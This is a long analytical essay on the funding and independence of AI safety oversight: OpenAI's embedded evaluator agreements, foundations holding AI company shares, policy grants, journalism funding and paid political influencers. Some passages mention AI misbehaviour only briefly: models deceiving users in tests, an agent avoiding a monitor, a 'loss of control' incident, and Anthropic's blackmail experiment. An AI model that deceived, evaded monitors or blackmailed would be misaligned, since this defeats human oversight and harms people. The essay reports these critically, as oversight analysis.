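The evaluators respond to these objections by saying that they can tell readers about the restrictions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings. Its reports will also list questions it could not assess. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

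Transluce published its main terms before starting work, so readers can judge the conditions before they know whether the report will be favourable. That is an improvement on some earlier arrangements. In the summer's pilot review, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In the 2025 contract excerpts, even the terms of the agreement were confidential.

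The value of this right will depend on how specific the evaluators can be. "OpenAI's redactions did not affect our conclusions" is useful if readers trust the evaluator. From "OpenAI declined to confirm two statements about how often staff switched off a monitor", readers would learn what to ask about next. They would learn almost nothing from "Restrictions limited parts of our analysis", because they could not know whether the missing evidence made the company look better or worse.

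What the evaluators never see also matters. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused to show it a particular set of tests, but it can't report a set that nobody mentioned. METR can describe the limits of its work on one training run, but it can't estimate how many problems it would have found in the others. The scope of an assessment may therefore matter more than the right to redact, because at least one outsider has read the material that is redacted.

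OpenAI can act on findings that Transluce is not allowed to publish. Its Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete report, including the unpublished material about internal models. If the committee delayed a model because of the report, the assessment would have changed a decision, though outsiders might learn of this only from OpenAI.

### Altman's pledge of employee-level access

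Much of the criticism in November concerned a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to admit independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Anthropic had already made the same pledge after the details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Transluce said in its announcement that its own access is "not comparable to" the level Altman promised.

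Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews and messages can direct an evaluator to things it would not have thought to request. An evaluator with access to a database can answer the questions it already has, but an engineer who has worked on the system for two years may know that those are the wrong questions to ask.

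Mother Jones argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but the assessors themselves have published most of the terms it criticised. The magazine also cited METR's October proposal that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

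METR's wording gives the pledge a workable meaning. No company lets every employee see everything, so "employee-level access" is vague until someone specifies which employee. An OpenAI researcher studying deception in models could presumably read the training code, run new experiments and ask a colleague about an odd result. Apollo will be able to do some of this, with selected models and approved colleagues. Transluce will have six weeks, including the Christmas holidays, and will have to ask for anything beyond the agreed materials.

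A larger gap, as thezvi pointed out, is that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. An evaluator could find that every model in the study behaved well and still not know whether managers had ignored a warning or skipped a test before a release. The projects funded by the AI Safety Fund had the same gap, but their researchers had no access to internal records. The evaluators at OpenAI will be better placed to investigate because they will work inside the company, but they have been assigned other subjects. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

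Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and warned that the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

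The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI was punishing people for helping outsiders. Employees can break confidentiality rules for good or bad reasons, and thezvi took no position on whether OpenAI was justified. The three researchers have an obvious grievance, but they also know firsthand how OpenAI treated its last group of outside investigators. Whatever the truth of their case, employees who meet the new assessors may remember the dismissals. Even those on the approved list, with permission to talk, may say too little. The attestation rule makes this worse, because asking the company to confirm a statement could reveal who made it.

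### The case for starting small

The evaluators do not claim that the pilots are enough. Transluce calls its work a first step and says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight. But Transluce will be able to read many transcripts from training and testing, as well as models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. Outsiders have rarely had access to such material. If Transluce had insisted on employee-level access, it might have learned nothing about OpenAI's tests this winter.

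A pilot can also settle open practical questions, such as how many redactions OpenAI will request, how long an attestation takes and whether a six-week visit is long enough to find anything important. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones. OpenAI expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Readers can check whether it does by comparing the terms of Transluce's second assessment with those of the first.

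Outside evaluation has already affected public debate. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models prompted concern among researchers and calls for new regulation. Calls for regulation fall short of a changed decision, but they are stronger evidence of usefulness than a citation in a paper's introduction.

The companies' main worry is that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That experience is one reason to want its opinion, but it also means that people who have seen one company's training methods may soon be working inside another. Even if no documents are stolen, knowing that a rival's approach worked could save a company months of failed experiments.

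This concern justifies some of the restrictions better than others. Company devices, background checks and removing technical details from reports make it harder to pass on trade secrets. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, which in other industries usually make people wait before taking a job where their knowledge would create a conflict. A ban on describing how an internal model behaves does much less to protect trade secrets. A rival could not build the model from a statement that it deceived its users in 3 percent of tests. The rival might learn that the model existed and roughly how capable it was, but the evaluator could often leave that out.

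Some security risks are unrelated to competition. A detailed account of how an agent could avoid a monitor might help criminals, or teach the trick to future models trained on the report. A responsible-disclosure period, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, deals with this risk without suppressing the finding permanently. OpenAI's protocols include such periods. Another possible approach appears in an excerpt from the older contracts, which ended confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

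OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. California sued the company in the same week as the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A critical report by an evaluator could become evidence in such a case. This gives OpenAI equally strong incentives to fix problems and to be careful about what evaluators write down.

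### AEF-1 and minimum conditions

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. However, the AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets out minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report.

Documenting the conditions is a smaller commitment than meeting all of them, but it would still help. The four agreements are hard to compare because each organisation has described its own differently. If all of them reported their access, funding and publication rights against the same list, readers could see where one evaluator had accepted less than another and whether the terms improved from year to year.

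An assessment could meet a minimum standard such as AEF-1 and still fall far short of what Altman promised. The standard would have more effect if evaluators refused to work below it. At present, an evaluator that insists on reporting about internal models risks losing the assignment to one that does not. If the main evaluators all held to the same minimum, OpenAI could still turn one away but would gain much less by doing so.

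## Foundations whose money comes from AI company shares

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money needs another source of funding. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, relies on grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient recommends donations for wealthy people, mainly Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. If Anthropic's shares rise, the couple's charities have more money to give away, and some of that money may reach Redwood even if Redwood never signs a contract with Anthropic.

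Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading developers is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on what investors think the companies are worth. This describes the OpenAI Foundation much better than Coefficient.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It can appoint the company's board and owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. That implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports a valuation of $1.3 trillion from a recent private funding round. At that price the stake would be worth about $338 billion, or somewhat less if the new investors' shares reduced the Foundation's percentage.

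The OpenAI Foundation made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026). In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It has also committed $25 billion to AI resilience and medical research together "in the years ahead", according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

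The grants the Foundation has announced give a better idea of its priorities. The first round, covered in The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, gave $40.5 million to more than 200 organisations. In April 2026 the Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences, and in June Sam Altman announced more than $130 million for AI resilience, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). Resilience accounts for nearly half of the money in these three rounds.

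However, much of that may have little to do with alignment. The resilience programme covers the prevention of engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It is unclear how much went to model safety or which groups received it, though Zaremba promised more detail about the first grants in each area. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. The Korean version of Zaremba's essay describes model safety as strengthening human control over the models OpenAI develops. That may be a loose translation, but if it is accurate, some of the money could pay for work the company would have had to do anyway.

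Most of the news on the OpenAI Foundation's home page from August and September 2026 is about subjects other than AI safety, including health data, weather or crop forecasts for small farmers, and voice technology. The main safety item is the appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the Foundation's board. He may influence OpenAI more in that role than a grant would, because the board oversees the company as well as the donations.

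The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors compiled largely from public information, estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. It counts two staff on these grants, compared with 70 at Coefficient, which it estimates will give $1 billion. If those guesses are right, the Foundation will give $125 million per staff member and Coefficient about $14 million. Two people can't investigate many small proposals, so they will probably favour large grants to organisations they already know.

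### Coefficient Giving's donors

Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, at about $10 billion. Neither the couple nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI, although they had given $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017. Their Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, a little over 2 percent of these combined assets. Anthropic's value has risen a lot since then, but even a tenfold increase would bring the stake to only $5 billion, compared with about $21 billion in other assets.

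In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit so that any large return would go to charity. Tuna said they also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move stops them from profiting personally, but their charitable budget still grows when Anthropic does well. They have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any or what it plans to fund.

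The couple may have a larger stake in Meta, which also trains AI models, than in Anthropic. Moskovitz made most of his money from Facebook, which Meta owns. If he still holds much of that money in Meta shares, Coefficient's budget depends on an AI developer even without Anthropic. But Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a setback for AI would probably hurt its shares less than Anthropic's.

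Coefficient wants more donors. Other donors, including Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, committed more than $200 million to its projects in 2025. But the two funds they helped to start are for work on lead poisoning and economic growth, so Coefficient's AI safety work still seems to depend mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimates for 2026 add up to roughly $1.8 billion across all the donors it lists, with some double counting, and Coefficient accounts for more than half. A group that Coefficient turns down can apply elsewhere, but no other donor on the list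 has nearly as much to give.

### The grants to Redwood and Resolution

Stan reported a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood, whereas Coefficient Giving describes more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may cover one year, but that is a guess. Either figure is a large increase over an earlier Open Philanthropy grant, which gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. By Coefficient Giving's figure, the new funding comes to about $35 million a year.

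The earlier grant was for general support, as were four others from Open Philanthropy totalling $9.42 million. General support funds the organisation rather than a particular study, so Redwood could change its research plans without asking the donor to approve a new project. Few of the company programmes allow this.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe that it would be aligned. Its researchers plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to have AI systems do much of the reasoning. Resolution described this agenda publicly before announcing the grant, and admitted that all of its approaches could fail.

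Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. These conditions give Resolution a reason to grow quickly, but not to reach a conclusion that AI companies would like. Resolution hopes to find "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard", which could be very unwelcome to a company trying to sell more capable models. The money has not stopped Resolution from criticizing developers, whom the announcement accuses of building a dangerous technology very fast.

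Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and the funding took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient has simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needs the active consent of only one person besides the main investigator. An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to get leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days. Fast decisions help researchers who would otherwise wait months, but they also let a few people determine which ideas get tens of millions of dollars.

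### The expected $40 billion a year

Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger compared to four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. The figure is a model projection that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe had published a similar estimate in May 2026 of at least $37 billion a year in "intended" philanthropy from the leading American AI companies.

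Both figures cover giving to all charitable causes. If donors gave a hypothetical 5 percent of $40 billion to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the donors in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. But many of the new donors may prefer global health or animal welfare.

Only one of Berger's two conditions has since been met. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would do so in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). The day before Anthropic's debut, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said only that listing was something the company would "obviously consider in the future".

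Even after Anthropic's listing, much of the money is not yet available. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. WFTV quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The company will wholly own the fund, so this money is closer to direct company funding than to funding from an independent foundation. It may not pay for much outside safety research. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety and interpretability work inside the company and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers whose jobs AI affects.

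The value of such pledges can change quickly. In early October 2026, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, which would have made the 5 percent worth $100 billion. By November some were considering $1.1 trillion, or $55 billion for the fund, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On the first day of trading, the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion before falling. Taylor told The Business Times that the industry was in a bubble, although he expected AI to produce real economic value (*Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*).

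### How much influence the shares give a donor

If a safety group's report cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose $13 billion even on the lower estimate of its stake, or 13 years of grants at $1 billion a year. The same percentage fall in Anthropic's value would cost the nonprofit that holds the couple's shares $50 million at their 2025 value, less than Coefficient committed to AI safety in an average week of August 2026. Both have a financial interest in a favourable report, but the Foundation's is far stronger.

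The Hugging Face investigation is a poor test of whether these interests matter. Redwood helped to expose serious failures at OpenAI, and Coefficient praised the work and gave it more money. But Coefficient's main donors had a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest rival, and none in OpenAI. An equally damaging report about Anthropic, followed by an equally generous renewal, would be much better evidence of independence.

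A donor with shares can still influence which questions researchers study. Coefficient's staff expect that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they encourage favoured groups to propose bigger projects, so researchers who share that view have an advantage. This selection effect comes more from the staff's beliefs than from the share price. Philanthropists can also support ideas that developers have little reason to fund. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who funds the grantmaker SFF, include speed limits on AI development and committees that could veto it. The AI Safety Fund, to which Tallinn and four developers contributed, did not ask for proposals of this kind.

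Donors have much less control over results than developers that pay for testing. OpenAI can approve or redact its assessors' reports, but Moskovitz's investment gives him no such right over Redwood's papers. A grantee may still soften a report to please a donor.

Losing funding can be a greater risk with a foundation than with a developer. If OpenAI stopped paying Apollo, Apollo could still work for other developers, whereas Resolution currently has nobody to replace Coefficient. But a developer can withdraw access to its models as well as its money, while Coefficient can withdraw only money. The OpenAI Foundation has more power than either, because it can stop a grant and also appoints the board of OpenAI, the company that decides who gets access to the models. Its grants therefore deserve nearly as much suspicion as OpenAI's own.

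A fall in share prices could also cut safety budgets, even if nobody wanted to punish a researcher. Coefficient is helping groups expand now partly because it expects new donors later. It has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. If the new donors don't appear, groups that hired on this scale may have to lay off staff when their grants run out.

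When AI progress is gradual, tying safety money to the companies' success should match funding to need. Faster progress should raise the value of the shares as safety work becomes more urgent, while a stall would leave less money but also less urgent work. A serious accident, however, could destroy a developer's value overnight, leaving the foundations that own its shares with the least to spend just when the public most needed an independent investigation.

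Having several donors helps only if they don't all own the same kind of shares. FAR.AI, one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which protects it if one of them loses interest. A group with ten donors who all work at Anthropic could lose most of its income if Nasdaq share prices fell sharply in a single week.

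## Paid policy writers, journalists, creators and advocates

AI companies, their executives and the foundations that own their shares also pay for policy papers, local news, online videos and election advertising. Little of this work involves experiments that another laboratory could repeat, so readers can easily mistake a popular argument for a well-supported one. The standard for a usable result depends on whether the writer is trying to investigate, report or persuade.

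Policy analysis is useful if it could have reached a different answer, other specialists have checked it, and a government or company has used it. For example, an economist might estimate how much income tax a country would lose if AI replaced a tenth of its office workers, and the finance ministry might change its budget plans. Journalism is useful when it tells people something true that they did not know and somebody acts on it. A local newspaper might discover, for instance, that a planned data centre will use twice as much water as its owner told the council. Advocates usually take their facts from other people's research, and their work is useful when they bring a true and important claim to voters or legislators who then decide differently. But a false claim can also change a law, so a campaign's success is not evidence that its claims were true.

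### Policy grants and fellowships

In April 2026 OpenAI published policy proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and promised to support outsiders who tested, challenged or built on them. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the 14 projects it chose in August from more than 400 responses. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in model credits. The average project gets about $71,000 in cash, roughly a third of the average Superalignment Fast Grant, and lasts six months. The researchers will report their results in 2027.

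Applicants wrote their own questions, but OpenAI wrote the paper they were responding to and picked the winners. Nine projects are about economic opportunity and five about making society more resilient. Only three deal directly with dangerous uses or failures of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs of uncontrolled recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps making itself more capable without people directing it. It also plans to create a common way for laboratories to classify such incidents and decide when to alert one another or a government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share information about how AI affects biological risks, and the Council on Strategic Risks will teach national-security staff about AI safety.

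The call probably selected for topics that suit OpenAI. Two projects will study a "Right to AI", and the Abundance Institute will compare how American states can supply more electricity to data centres while benefiting local people. The researchers may reach critical conclusions, but a right to AI would probably bring OpenAI more customers, and the company runs its models in data centres. OpenAI invited challenges to its assumptions, but none of the 14 summaries describes a project that mainly aims to show that one of OpenAI's proposals is wrong. The Tax Foundation could still reach a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes, because it will compare ways to raise public money as AI shifts income between workers and companies.

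An OpenAI-funded project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore includes an unusually clear test. Its researchers will use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, then compare the simulations with how people responded to earlier policies. If the two differ, the method has failed, regardless of which result OpenAI would prefer.

Anthropic's fellows in economics and policy work more closely with the company that pays them. The group that USC Viterbi announced for January 2027 has no results yet. If the track works like the rest of the Fellows Program, Anthropic's staff will propose the research questions and supervise the work. The programme's Python requirement suits people who analyse large datasets better than lawyers or historians. Anthropic also campaigns for particular AI laws, so a fellow who found that one of them would do more harm than good would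 have to tell a supervisor whose employer supports it.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive, came from writers who chose their own question. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it in April 2025, gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. In September 2025, the group reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page. That was five months after the scenario appeared, so the donations probably paid mostly for later work. The group told potential donors they would be backing the team and its general kind of work, not any specific activity.

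None of these sources lists an AI developer as a funder. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as the source of the fund's support for the AI Futures Project. This connection doesn't seem to have made the group friendly to developers. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has criticised that company's safety practices. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them.

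The scenario's website had about a million visitors. The group has also run about 35 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company. Two players said the game led them to change careers. That is a small number, but a reported career change is better evidence of influence on decisions than a website visit.

In 2021 Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario for the years 2022 to 2026, which others can check against events. The AI Futures Project, which he directs, says it "held up well" and credits him with predicting that developers would turn language models into chatbots and that models would reason in written steps. An outsider could assess the scenario more fairly by scoring every prediction, including the failures, and comparing them with other people's forecasts from the same year.

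The title *AI 2027* makes the forecast look more certain than its authors were. They told donors they wanted to write another ending with a slower timeline, to show that they were not confident AGI would arrive by 2027 or soon after. A common way to grade such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. If AGI did not arrive by a given date, a forecaster who had given it a 20 percent chance would score 0.04, and one who had given it 80 percent would score 0.64. The scenario would be equally wrong in both cases, but the first forecaster would have misled readers far less.

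### Local journalism

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pays for journalism through its People-First AI Fund. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits on 1 October 2026, an average of about $307,000 each. Journalism is one of the fund's three priorities, alongside community services and the arts. An equal split would give journalism nearly $17 million, many times the cash that OpenAI gave the 14 policy projects.

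The grants are unrestricted, and newsrooms may use any company's AI products or none. The terms don't give the Foundation a say over stories. However, the fund is meant to help organisations explore how AI can help their work, not to pay reporters to investigate AI companies. Honolulu Civil Beat, for instance, uses AI to make the records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search. If a reporter used that tool to find a broken promise or a hidden conflict of interest, the public would benefit, but the story wouldn't add to what is known about AI safety.

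Local newsrooms will nevertheless have to cover the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, so many of these newsrooms will report on disputes in which AI companies have a stake. An editor who has just hired two people with the Foundation's money may hesitate before publishing a harsh story about OpenAI, even if the Foundation would never complain. Most of this year's recipients are new to the fund, which suggests that renewals are uncommon. This should reduce, but cannot remove, the temptation to please the donor.

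Some of the money will pass through other organisations. The American Journalism Project received a grant and supports a network of nonprofit newsrooms, and the Colorado News Collaborative connects 200 local news organisations. A small newspaper could therefore benefit from the Foundation's money without applying for it, and its readers might not know. A note beside each relevant story would help. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer's article on AI safety campaigners mentions that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI.

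Readers cannot learn from a note about a story that an editor decided not to pursue. But the Foundation has published the full list of recipients, so a researcher could compare how often they and similar newsrooms without grants covered OpenAI before and after the grants were made. If only the recipients' critical coverage fell, that would be good evidence of influence.

### Build American AI's influencers

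In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the American AI industry, was paying social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity, and marketing agencies then encouraged them to warn followers about China's progress. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle posts political.

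*Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, an article in the Russian-language outlet The Insider, reports that agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one suggested script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI and might gain access to their children's data. Competition from China is real, but a creator who reads this script is presenting an advertiser's message as a personal discovery, which would mislead viewers even if every statement about China were accurate.

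One Instagram post to 1.4 million followers had a label that identified it as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. The Insider later found that the post had been edited to mention a partnership with Build American AI. The correction helps people who see the post now, but most of its audience had probably already seen the original.

Even with the corrected label, viewers learn little about who is paying, because Build American AI is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had received $500,000 by the end of 2025 from Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums to influence elections if they spend the money independently of candidates. The largest known donors to Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife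 Anna, who gave $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a total of $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from the same donors at $125 million, so Reuters may have counted only part of their giving.

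OpenAI has denied any corporate connection to Leading the Future or Build American AI, said it gave neither group money or other support, and described the Brockmans' gift as personal. That may be true, but one of the donors helps run OpenAI and may gain financially if Congress passes the rules his political group prefers. Philanthropists whose money comes from company shares usually don't run the company. The Brockmans backed out of a promise to give another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Reuters.

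The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political spending, lists OpenAI among the companies and individuals that have given more than $180 million to AI-related political groups before the 2026 elections. This may not contradict OpenAI's denial, which concerned only two organisations.

Build American AI also spent between $500,000 and $600,000, according to Transformer, on advertisements that asked people to help America "beat China" and leave their contact details. The group then described more than 500,000 people as grassroots advocates. If the advertisements produced nearly all of those names, each cost about a dollar. People who leave their contact details may sincerely agree with the message, but they are much weaker evidence of public support than half a million people who had organised themselves.

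### Anthropic and Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress had set up to oppose Leading the Future (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and the nonprofit both supported, among other things, transparency rules for the most advanced models, limits on exports of AI chips, and regulation of AI that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also opposed a federal law that would override state AI laws without putting stronger safeguards in their place. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

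Anthropic has disclosed this direct company funding, which makes it easier to judge than Build American AI's money. Anthropic argued that the policies would not benefit it as a developer, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument is reasonable for transparency rules but less convincing for export controls, which would make it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips. In July, Anthropic (2026) also supported action against distillation attacks by rivals. A policy can protect both the public and the company that campaigns for it, but Anthropic should admit when a policy does both.

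Anthropic also said in July that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement did not mention this condition. A week after that announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help a New York candidate who favoured AI safety rules.

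Public First Action could obey the condition and still spend more on elections because of Anthropic's money. Suppose a group has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education only, the group can spend that on education and move the $10 million it had set aside for education to elections. It would then spend the same amount on education as it had planned and twice as much on elections, without using any of the company's money to support a candidate.

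By the end of June, Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The remaining $60 million was more than twice what it is known to have given its own super PACs. The table, based mostly on Koltai's analysis of election records, shows where the two networks sent some of their money.

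| Payer | Recipient | Main audience or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic voters | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican voters | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | Build American AI | Campaigns on AI policy | $500,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Support for Democratic candidates | $15.4 million |
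| Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | Support for Republican candidates | $7.9 million |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | Support for both parties | $1 million |

Both networks tailor their messages to each party's voters. One Leading the Future affiliate praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's affiliates also backed candidates from both parties. Koltai found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Advertisements that leave it out may help elect someone who will support the donor's AI policy, but voters cannot learn anything about AI from them, so they do not meet even the modest standard of repeating a true claim about AI to a larger audience.

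### ControlAI's sponsored videos

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, pays established video makers to cover the subject. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with another creator received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science programme *SciShow*, which received 1.8 million views. The article does not name ControlAI's donors, so it does not show whether any of the money came from AI company shares.

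Other groups use similar methods. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60 percent of their content during that time to be about AI's effects on society. This sets the subject but allows different opinions. For example, creators can discuss job losses instead of human extinction. Build American AI's agencies suggested both the subject and the opinion.

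Sponsored creators do not always share their sponsor's views. Hank Green, who made the paid *SciShow* episode with ControlAI, said he leans toward thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the possibility seriously. He wants his viewers to hear several opinions. That makes the sponsorship less like a paid endorsement, but viewers still need to know about it because the sponsor influenced the choice of subject.

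The large difference in views shows that ControlAI can buy attention, but not that anyone learned something true. A person may watch for a few seconds, remember only the title, or come away believing something the video never said. The title of one sponsored video, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, is better suited to attracting viewers than to explaining how uncertain the risk is.

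Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic blackmail experiment much like the one in the study of agentic misalignment. Few people watched it at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The research had not become any better or more important. A viewer who concluded that chatbots were already trying to murder people would have misunderstood the study, which was an artificial test designed to provoke bad behaviour.

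A better test would randomly assign 1,000 people to watch a sponsored video and 1,000 to watch an unrelated one. A month later, researchers could ask both groups whether the chatbot had threatened a real person or a character in a test. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second answered correctly, the video would have taught the answer to an extra 200 people per 1,000. These numbers are invented. Such a study would cost little compared with the sponsorships, and it would also show whether a video made people more confident of something false.

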